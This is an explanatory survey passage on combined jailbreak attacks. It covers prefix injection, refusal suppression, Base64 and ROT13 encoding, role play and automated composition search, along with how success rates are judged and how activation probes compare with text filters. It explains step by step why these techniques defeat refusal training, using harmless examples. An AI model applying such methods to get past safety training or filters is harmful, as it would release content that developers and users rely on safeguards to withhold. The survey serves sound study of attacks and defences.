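# Jailbreaks that combine several prompt transformations, and defences that read a model's internal activations

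## Refusal training, prompt transformations and the two places a defence can look

Companies that turn large language models into chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media from its first release (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023). Many of them keep the request but change its presentation, for example by putting it in a story or a cipher. A combined attack applies two or more such changes to the same request.

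Since 2023, researchers have asked whether combining prompt transformations defeats refusal when a single transformation fails, and whether defences that read a model's internal activations catch attacks that text-based defences miss.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal comes mostly from a stage after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, ran a version small enough to follow in full. They took three pretrained models and fine-tuned them on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers, plus 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal that GPT-4o had written. Fine-tuning of this kind adjusts the model's weights to make the target reply more probable. For a prompt x and a target reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

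L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token after everything before it. A model that would have opened its reply to a harmful prompt with a helpful sentence learns to open with an apology. Refusals made up under 5% of the training pairs, yet the two larger models afterwards refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts and the smallest more than 75%.

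Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse without an explicit rule, and this tendency spreads from the training prompts to others that the model processes similarly. Lu and colleagues measured this similarity by how far a training step on one prompt shifts the output on another. By that measure, harmful prompts are close to harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process, and the three models also refused more than 20% of those harmless prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) attribute false refusals of prompts such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" to the refusal sentences in the training data, which push a model towards superficial cues. When they trained on the reasons for refusing and left out the refusals themselves, false refusals fell and safety stayed about the same.

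The same reliance on surface cues can fail in the other direction, and large developers run into it as well. OpenAI's method, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, has a fine-tuning stage and then a reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model generates replies and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. For the reasoning model o3 the reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly. Yuan and colleagues show o3 answering a dangerous technical question in full when it reads like an engineering exercise, and refusing when a slightly blunter sentence asks for exactly the same information. For GPT-5 they changed the reward to

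r = h · s

with h for how helpful the reply is and s for how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply now earns nothing however helpful it is, and the training signal depends less on guessing the user's intent from the wording.

A model can easily reach a high refusal rate on harmful prompts if it also refuses harmless ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, includes a test with 2,000 harmful prompts in jailbreak form and 250 harmless prompts in the same style. One comparison model, K2-V2, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Olmo 3.1 Think refused 71.7% and answered 92.3%. The 3.0 version refused 25.6% and answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

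### Four kinds of transformation

Wei and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a modified prompt P′ that an attacker submits in place of a prompt P, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. A transformation changes the wording, framing, format or encoding of a request but keeps what it asks for. For example, an encoded version of "How do I bake bread?" still asks how to bake bread. Some researchers call a transformation a "mutator" or "primitive".

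| Kind of transformation | The bread question afterwards |
|---|---|
| Tone or style | "ugh, my loaf came out like a brick again, how does anyone bake bread??" |
| Output format | "How do I bake bread? Answer as a JSON object with one field per step." |
| Framing or role | "You are a miller in a play, and your apprentice asks how to bake bread. Write your speech." |
| Encoding | "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" |

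JSON is a data format for computer programs. The last row uses ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so it is the only row where a person can't read the question at once. A defence that looks for suspicious words can find them in a harmful request rewritten in a different tone, but may find none in a request written in cipher.

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) divide jailbreaks more finely, into seven families with many subtypes, including persuasion, impersonation and false claims of administrator rights. They note that attackers often combine role play with other techniques. Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two failures of safety training: conflicting goals, and abilities that the safety training never covered.

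Combining transformations is function composition. Write s for the original sentence and f₁, f₂ for two transformations; the combined version is

g(s) = f₂(f₁(s))

which means: apply f₁, then apply f₂ to the result. Let f₁ add the sentence "Answer as a table." and let f₂ be ROT13. Then f₂(f₁(s)) is "Ubj qb V onxr oernq? Nafjre nf n gnoyr." With the order swapped, f₁(f₂(s)) is "Ubj qb V onxr oernq? Answer as a table." The ingredients are the same but the inputs differ. In the swapped version the format instruction stays in plain English, where both the model and any filter can read it.

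Some orders of transformations make no sense. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) builds combinations from twenty text transformations but excludes sequences that apply binary or Base64 encoding before changing whole words, because the encoding leaves no words to change. Huang also distinguishes between transforming the request and telling the model to transform its reply, and a combined attack can do both.

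A longer chain of transformations does not always make a stronger attack, because the model has to undo or at least understand every step before it can answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research group FAR.AI, allowed at most one encoding or media conversion per prompt because chains of them tended to produce text the models could not parse. Adding a transformation may therefore make the model less likely to refuse but also less able to give a good answer. Finding out which effect is larger requires an experiment that can distinguish them.

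### What counts as a success

Studies report the attack success rate, or ASR. Take n harmful requests x₁ to xₙ, transform each, send it to the model and collect the replies r₁ to rₙ. A judge J, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, gives each reply 1 for success or 0 for failure. Then

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ, rᵢ)

The judge compares the reply with the original request xᵢ, so a fluent reply to some other question should score 0.

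Wei and colleagues sorted replies into three outcomes: the model refuses, it answers the request, or the outcome is unclear because the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic. With the bread question in cipher, an unclear reply might decode the sentence to "How do I bake bread?" and stop there. Calculating a success rate requires counting each reply as a success or a failure, and judges disagree mainly about how to count the unclear ones.

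Scoring methods can disagree so much that an attack appears to succeed almost always under one and almost never under another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and scored them in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences and 2.7% with a language model following a scoring rubric. The researchers reviewed 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

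That rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which made the general complaint that counting every non-refusal as a success greatly overstates what jailbreaks achieve. Its score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, as does a garbled reply with the lowest rating on both scales, which is the case that keyword matching gets wrong.

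Toxicity classifiers can miss successful jailbreaks because they look for offensive language, and a harmful answer can be polite, as Mu points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 replies. The best judge, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. Judges that ask a language model for one overall verdict did worse. Timm and colleagues apply a stricter test, scoring compliance, relevance and harmful content separately and requiring a reply to pass all three.

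Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it mistakes for successes, the rate to expect is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose that attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and that the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on the first model, the measured success rate is 0.60. If those rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, it is 0.46. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally vulnerable. Transformations can distort measured rates in the same way, since a judge may misread replies in an odd format more often than plain ones.

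Many studies count a request as broken if any one of K attempts succeeds, so the reported success rate also depends on K. When each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that p = 0.01 gives 1% after one attempt and about 60% after ninety. A search through many combinations makes many attempts, so part of its success may come from repetition alone. A fair test gives the simple attack the same number of attempts.

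### Reading text and reading activations

Refusal training works inside the model. The simplest second layer of defence a developer can add is a text filter, a separate classifier whose only input is the text going into or coming out of the model. Giarrusso and colleagues list OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard as examples. Some filters check the request and some check the reply. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built at Anthropic, reads the reply together with the request that prompted it. A filter that cannot decode ROT13 cannot interpret "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?", even if the model behind it decodes the sentence easily.

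Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes text. In the four base models that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, examined, each vector holds between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. If a model can answer an encoded question, it must have worked out the meaning somewhere along the way, and the hope is that some trace of a harmful meaning shows up in these vectors whatever the request looked like on the surface. A probe is a small classifier that looks for that trace. Tsatsos took the activations at one layer, averaged them over the last eight tokens of each prompt, and trained a linear probe on a few hundred prompts with labels of "safe" or "unsafe". The probe computes

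score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights of the same length and b is a learned constant. If the score exceeds a threshold, often zero, the probe flags the input. This costs very little, because the model has already computed h.

Two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. Let w = (2, −1), b = −1 and the threshold be 0. A harmful request with h = (2, 1) scores 2·2 − 1·1 − 1 = 2, and the probe flags it. A harmless one at (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and passes. Now the attacker rewrites the harmful request. If the new wording moves its activations to (3, 3), the score is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, exactly as before: the point has moved at right angles to w, and the probe cannot register such a move. If the new wording moves them to (1, 2), the score falls to 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and the request gets through. So the success of a transformation against a probe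 depends on the direction in which it pushes the activations, and two transformations together may push further than either does alone. (Refusal has a direction of its own in this space, along which refused and answered requests differ.)

One measure of how well any such detector works, whether it reads text or activations, is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. This rate matters a lot in practice because most traffic is harmless. At a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag ten thousand of every million harmless requests. Developers therefore often choose the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

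The other number, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if two harmful requests score 2 and 0.5 and two harmless ones score 1 and −1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With the threshold at 0, the detector catches both harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the two harmless ones.

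Tsatsos's results show why a probe should be compared with a classifier that reads only the text. On XSTest, where both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, his probes reached an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931, against 0.728 for a simple classifier based on the prompt's characters. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's to 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, though they flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions. The probes had evidently learned in part to detect harmful-sounding language, which a text filter can also detect. His text classifier was also far weaker than a fine-tuned language model doing the same job.

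A detector can stop working while its AUROC stays good. Suppose a change of tone lowers all four scores in the small example by 1.2. Their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.75, but with the threshold still at 0 the detector catches one harmful request instead of two. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a real case in which rewording requests lowered a detector's AUROC by at most 0.03. Yet when harmful requests that the detector flagged in plain form were reframed as persuasion, it flagged only 11% of them.

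## The 2023 study that first measured combined attacks

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested combined attacks and their individual components on the same harmful requests, publishing the results that July. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which have all long been replaced, so the success rates don't describe current models. The study's two explanations of why safety training fails and its argument about how strong a defence has to be are still used.

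### Competing objectives

A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals don't conflict on most prompts. When they do, Wei and colleagues call them competing objectives. An attacker can create such a conflict by writing a prompt on which refusing would go against the other two goals.

The study's simplest example is prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its reply with a given sentence of cheerful agreement. The model complies because writing the sentence is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusal training mostly raises the probability of an apology at the very start of a reply, where the agreement now appears. Each later token depends on the ones before it, and in the model's training text, people who have just agreed to help rarely refuse in the next sentence. The model is therefore unlikely to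 apologise after agreeing, and it continues with an answer.

Refusal suppression works on the same opening tokens by forbidding apologies, disclaimers and other words common in refusals. The most probable openings left are then the beginnings of answers. Style injection can have a similar effect less directly, for example by allowing only short words, which rules out the model's usual formal refusal.

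Wei and colleagues tested whether the specific wording mattered. When they changed the injected sentence to "Hello!", which commits the model to nothing, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 0.22 to 0.06 (from 7 to 2 of 32 requests). When they inverted the rules of refusal suppression so that they invited apologies, it fell from 0.25 to 0.00 (from 8 to 0 of 32). The counts are small, but both changes are in the direction the explanation predicts.

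### Mismatched generalization

The second explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to handle inputs unlike any of the examples it learned to refuse. On those inputs, it may follow instructions without the tendency to refuse.

The study's main example is Base64, a standard code that writes any data in 64 printable characters. It turns "How do I bake bread?" into "SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=". GPT-4 probably learned Base64 from its pretraining text, but its safety training probably contained no requests written in it. The same reasoning applies to ROT13, text without vowels, unusual output formats and prompts that hide a request among unrelated tasks.

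Wei and colleagues could confirm both explanations only indirectly, because the companies kept the models and their training data private. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood.

### Why one attack can use both

The two failures involve different parts of the exchange. Encoding changes the request so that it no longer resembles the examples the model learned to refuse, while prefix injection and refusal suppression constrain the reply so that a refusal is hard to begin. A prompt can do both, as long as the model can still decode the request. Even if the model then recognises the request as harmful, the constraints on the reply make it hard to refuse.

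The Base64 attack is already a small combination, since it encodes the request and asks for an encoded reply. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded on 3 of the 32 requests and encoding only the reply on 2. Encoding both succeeded on 11, so at least six requests got an answer only when both were encoded. On Claude the counts were 0, 1 and 12. Wei and colleagues suggest that whether a model refuses depends partly on the words it has already written, and that an encoded reply weakens this cue.

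### Thirty methods and two sets of requests

The study compared 30 methods, counting a control that sent each request unchanged. Some were single techniques, some were altered versions such as the "Hello!" prefix, and four were popular prompts from a website where users shared jailbreaks. In two others a language model helped to disguise the request. Three were deliberate combinations:

- Combination 1 used prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64.
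- Combination 2 added style injection.
- Combination 3 also asked for the content of a particular website, with some formatting constraints.

Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their results before publication and withheld the exact prompts for the strongest attacks.

The main test set had 32 requests. It included all 16 harmful examples used to evaluate GPT-4 in its technical report, and 16 more from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had used examples like these to guide safety training, so it was hard to get the models to comply with them.

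GPT-4 wrote 500 harmful requests for a second set. The researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 338, and then any that GPT-4 or Claude answered without a jailbreak, leaving 317. They did not look at this set until they had collected all the replies, so they could not have tuned the attacks to it. They tested only the three best attacks from the first stage on this set.

Each model ran at temperature 0, so it picked the most probable token at every step. The three researchers labelled more than 5,500 replies by hand, because many were in code or full of decoding errors. They counted a reply as a success if it was harmful and on topic, without grading its accuracy or usefulness. They also put one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", through every attack to see whether the model could follow the format.

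### What the combinations achieved

The table gives success rates on the 32 curated requests.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Prefix injection | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Base64 request and reply | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Style injection (short words) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia article | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Combination 1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
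| Combination 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Combination 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Most single techniques scored below 0.4 on both models. The clearest exception was hiding the request among unrelated tasks, which scored 0.44 on GPT-4 and 0.47 on Claude. All three combinations scored higher than that.

On GPT-4 every added layer raised the success rate, but on Claude the last one, website content, did not help. The rate on Claude fell from 0.84 to 0.81, a difference of one request, which is too small to show that the layer did harm. The larger set shows the same pattern on Claude, with 0.89 for Combination 2 and 0.87 for Combination 3, a difference within the margin of error. On GPT-4 the last layer added much less in the larger set than in the smaller one, raising the rate from 0.86 to 0.93. Website content may have added nothing on Claude because asking for a Wikipedia article had never worked there by itself,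 though the same was true of prefix injection, which was part of all three combinations. Wei and colleagues did not remove techniques one at a time, so their results can't show which ones mattered.

AIM, a popular prompt from the website, combines role play with a required opening for each reply. It succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even the unicorn question when it came inside AIM. That training did not carry over to other attacks. For each of the 32 requests, at least one tested method worked on Claude and at least one worked on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that training against particular attacks is not enough, and that combinations may be the hardest to defend against because simple techniques can combine in so many ways. In 2024, researchers applied automated search systems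 to that problem.

Two checks make the highest figures less impressive. When the researchers sampled GPT-4's replies at temperature 1, Combination 3 dropped from 0.94 to 0.84, though Combination 2 rose slightly to 0.74. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* later retested all three combinations among 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and graded how useful the replies were. Most of the 37 attacks failed to produce high-quality answers, and scores were usually well below those first published. Newer safety training may explain part of the difference.

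The StrongREJECT team also found that the attacks made models less capable. They ran the attacks on Dolphin, a model that almost never refused because its makers had removed its safety training. The attacks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Success rates that ignore answer quality, like those of Wei and colleagues, therefore probably overstate how much a complicated prompt helps an attacker.

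### Is a combination better than trying its parts?

A combination of three techniques could do better than each of them simply because different techniques work on different requests. An attacker could get that benefit without combining anything, by trying the three in turn. A fairer comparison is the chance that at least one of them works. If their success rates are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and they succeed independently, that chance is

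1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

For the ingredients of Combination 1 on GPT-4, this gives

1 − 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66 ≈ 0.61

and on Claude

1 − 1.00 × 0.84 × 0.62 ≈ 0.48

Combination 1 scored 0.56 on GPT-4, slightly below this benchmark, and 0.66 on Claude, well above it. Trying the three techniques separately might therefore have worked about as well on GPT-4, but it would have taken three attempts instead of one.

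The formula's weak point is its assumption that the techniques succeed independently. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and several techniques are likely to work on an easy one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the similar formula for repeated attempts may not hold when requests differ in difficulty. Suppose that half the requests are easy, and that each of three techniques works half the time on easy requests and never on hard ones. Each technique then works on 25% of requests on average, and the formula predicts that at least one will work on 58% of them. The true figure is 44%, because all three techniques fail on the hard half. If GPT-4's successes overlapped in this way, the real benchmark was below 0.61, and the combination may have beaten it.

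On GPT-4, the three techniques in Combination 1 succeeded individually on 7, 8 and 11 of the 32 requests, with Base64 the most successful. Trying all three separately would have succeeded on 11 requests if Base64's successes included all the others, and on 26 if none overlapped. Combination 1 succeeded on 18, so the published rates don't show whether combining the techniques worked better on GPT-4 than trying each one separately.

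On Claude, the three techniques in combination 1 got answers to 0, 5 and 12 requests when used alone, which is at most 17 different requests. Combination 1 got answers to 21, so at least four requests were answered under the combination but under none of its parts. This is the study's best evidence that techniques can work together, although it comes from one model and a small number of requests.

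The same comparison can be made for longer combinations such as Combination 3. Adding style injection and the Wikipedia request to the list of separate attempts raises its benchmark on GPT-4 to 0.81 or 0.84, depending on which of two tested style rules is included. The measured rate was 0.94. On Claude the benchmark is 0.53 or 0.61, and the measured rate was 0.81. The measured rate was above the benchmark on both models, though on GPT-4 the gap is only three or four requests.

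*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the hypothesis behind this comparison, that techniques a model resists individually can get past its safety training when combined. Other experiments from 2026 test when adding techniques helps an attack and when the techniques cancel each other out.

### Why the weaker model resisted

The three combination attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 0%, 3% and 3% of the time. The model refused none of the requests, but 97% to 100% of its replies were unclear, and it failed the harmless unicorn question in all three formats. It could not follow the prompts, so the low success rates are not evidence of better safety training. AIM, an attack in plain English, succeeded against it 97% of the time.

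GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it vulnerable to an attack that its weaker predecessor could not decode. Its difficulty reading other codes protected it from attacks that used them. With ROT13, 62% of its replies were unclear, and it answered one request about unlicensed guns with a list of font websites. Wei and colleagues expected this protection to disappear, and suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13.

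Work on newer models supports that expectation. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them involving ciphers, to harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. In the transcripts they examined more closely, Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Because the questions were harmless, these results show what a model can still do under an attack but not whether it would refuse.

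### The case for safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not fix either failure. Competing objectives come from what training rewards. They point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 builds. Its reinforcement-learning stage maximised a sum of roughly this form:

reward − β · (distance from the earlier model) + γ · (success at predicting ordinary text)

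The reward reflects human preferences, including preferences for safe answers. The other two terms, weighted by β and γ, keep the model close to what it was before this stage. A larger model trained on the same sum still has to trade safety against the other terms. The researchers suggest bringing human values into pretraining as one remedy.

Scale can worsen mismatched generalization, because a larger model learns more codes, languages and formats, and safety training has to cover all of them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity.

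Wei and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to filter requests to GPT-4. The filter would not understand a harmful request written in Base64, but GPT-4 would. If the attacker also asked for the reply in Base64, an equally weak filter on the output would miss that too. Human reviewers would also need a decoder. They add that models can help to find such gaps. When they asked Claude to disguise a prompt in a way it could later read, it sometimes chose Base64 by itself, and GPT-4 came up with Spanish written with numbers and symbols in place of letters.

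The argument for parity is strongest for attacks that a filter can't read. Even against these, a weak filter could block all unreadable text, though it would also turn away programmers who paste in encoded data for good reasons. It could also catch a harmful answer written in plain English, even if the request was encoded. Neither measure would help much if both the request and the answer looked like ordinary prose. The study did not test any filters, so its case for parity is inferred from the models' behaviour.

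A theoretical result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) supports part of that reasoning. The paper proves, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The models in the proof are artificial, so it does not show that filters for real chatbots must fail.

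One way to aim for parity is to have the model use its own abilities to judge requests. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training reasoning models on the text of safety rules and teaching them to think through those rules before they answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* reports an example in which a model decoded a disguised request for help with illegal activity, then declined it, citing the rules. The ability to decode had made GPT-4 easier to attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but here it helped the model refuse. A single example can't show how reliably this works.

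Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, which activation probes have but text filters don't. Researchers have since tested both kinds of defence against the same attacks.

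## Why combinations cannot be listed: two search systems of 2024 and the training response

Wei and colleagues wrote their combined attacks by hand. In 2024, researchers built programs that produce them automatically. One program draws combinations of transformations at random, and another searches for combinations that work against a chosen model. There are far too many possible combinations for a defender to list, but a defender can also sample from them and use the samples for safety training.

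### Counting the sequences

Huang's twenty text transformations include ciphers, reversals, Morse code and data formats. Each transformation f must have an inverse f⁻¹ that recovers the original text, so that f⁻¹(f(s)) = s. For example, reversing "bake bread" gives "daerb ekab", and ROT13 turns that into "qnreo rxno". Applying ROT13 again and reversing the result brings back "bake bread". Because every step has an inverse, a program can decode a model's encoded replies without human help, so it can test large numbers of combinations.

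If no transformation is repeated, 20 transformations can form 380 ordered sequences of length two (20 × 19), 6,840 of length three (20 × 19 × 18) and 116,280 of length four (20 × 19 × 18 × 17).

Not all of these sequences make sense. One rule, already mentioned, is against encoding a text before changing its words. Huang also puts format changes such as JSON and LaTeX (a typesetting language) last. Applying this second rule to those two formats alone removes 38 of the 380 pairs and 1,332 of the 6,840 triples. Some of the remaining sequences give identical results. For example, reversing the order of the words in "bake bread" and then spelling each word backwards gives "daerb ekab", the same as reversing the whole phrase in one step.

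The number grows further because a sequence can apply to either the request or the reply, and the other side can have any one of the twenty transformations or none. Each sequence therefore has 2 × 21 = 42 versions, which gives 287,280 for the triples before any exclusions. Huang estimates that there are thousands of valid compositions of two or three transformations, and the number was even larger in FAR.AI's July 2026 test of commercial models.

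### What 25 random draws achieve

Huang tested random compositions on the 320 harmful requests of HarmBench, a standard test set. For each request, the program drew n compositions and counted the request as broken if GPT-4o-mini judged at least one of the resulting answers unsafe. A single composition rarely worked, but drawing 25 per request broke between 83.8% and 91.2% of the requests.

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, shows how both can be true, where p is now the chance that one draw works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.838 at n = 25. This means (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.162. Taking the 25th root gives 1 − p ≈ 0.93, so p is about 7%. An attack that fails about thirteen times out of fourteen therefore has about an 84% chance of working at least once in 25 attempts. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the other models.

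| Model | Requests broken within 25 draws | Implied success per draw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.2% | 9.3% |

The calculation assumes that every request is equally hard to break. If each draw instead had a 30% chance of working on 84% of the requests and never worked on the other 16%, 25 draws would still break about 84% of the requests, but the average chance per draw would be 25%, not 7%. When difficulty varies, the figures in the last column are the lowest average success rates per draw that could produce the results. If p is 7% for every request, 100 draws will break 99.9% of them, but if 16% of the requests never break, the rate stays at 84% however many more draws the attacker makes.

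Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a spread of values. They assume that the requests' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After many attempts N, the share of requests that remain unbroken is then roughly

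C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. With a single p, this share shrinks by the same factor at every attempt. Here it shrinks much more slowly, because the requests that remain are increasingly the hard ones. With α = 0.4, a value from one of their simulations, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of only 2.5. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

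Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Feng and colleagues found that small random changes to a prompt succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 mini than a rival method on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. If a judge counts 1% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 22% of requests within 25 attempts. At 5.8%, the error rate of the best judge in Mu's comparison, the figure is 78%. The distortion in Huang's results is probably much smaller, since plain refusals are easy to recognise and a judge's errors tend to cluster on particular requests. Still, the true success rates may be noticeably lower than the published ones.

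Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, undisguised, at a setting where its replies varied. Using the StrongREJECT rubric, their judge found at least one successful reply for half of the requests. Huang ran his models at temperature 0, so the variation in their replies came from the transformations, and repetition can't explain much of his result.

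Huang also tried each of the twenty transformations once by itself and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. The success rates were comparable to those of the 25 random compositions. He concludes that a random composition may be about as effective, on average, as a single transformation. Combining transformations still gave the attacker thousands of different attacks instead of twenty.

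### A search that learns from its successes

*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that, unlike random drawing, uses earlier results. The system represents each attack as a short computer program that applies transformations in order. The program is separate from any particular request, so the researchers can run the same attack on many requests and estimate its success rate.

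The transformations include encodings, translation, persuasive rewriting and role play. Of the two more general ones, one adds any chosen text before or after the request, and the other runs any code that turns one text into another. With these two, the number of possible attacks has no fixed limit.

The search uses a language model to generate new attacks from examples. The system tests each new attack on a few harmful requests and keeps attacks that score above the average as examples for later rounds. The most efficient version also chooses successful examples more often.

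Across six models, the search produced 15,891 new attacks, and 2,656 of them (about one in six) had an estimated success rate of 40% or more. These estimates are rough because the system scored each attack on only five requests during the search. An attack with a true success rate of 20% has about a 26% chance of succeeding on at least two of five requests, and so reaching 40%. The judge, a version of GPT-4 with written instructions, agreed with human labels on 78% of replies, and 28% of the replies it labelled harmful were not. The 2,656 attacks therefore probably include quite a few weak ones.

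The researchers retested the ten best attacks against each model on 50 requests. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama 3 70B and 88% on GPT-3.5. For every model, the best new attack beat the best of 22 known attacks by 10 to 50 percentage points. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores from five requests, although they rely on the same judge.

Doumbouya and colleagues also grouped 10,460 of the attacks by the number of transformations they contained. Success generally rose with that number, which they take as support for Wei and colleagues' idea that combining attacks makes them more successful. But the search favoured successful attacks, so the sample was not random. A long program that happened to work became an example for later rounds, and the language model would tend to propose more programs like it than like the long programs that failed. Later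 rounds may also have produced programs that were both longer and better for other reasons, such as better wording.

A fairer test would compare the success rates of randomly drawn programs of each length. In Huang's experiment, which comes close to this for text encodings, the average composition did about as well as a single transformation. The two results are compatible. Adding transformations may do little for the average attack, and experiments from 2026 found some pairings that fail, but a larger space still contains more strong attacks for a search to find.

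Much of the search's success also came from specialised transformations that people had already designed. When the search could use only the two general transformations, its best twenty attacks on GPT-4o had an average success rate below 70% even after 80 rounds. With the specialised transformations, the average passed 80% by the tenth round.

### Attacks that work on one model and fail on another

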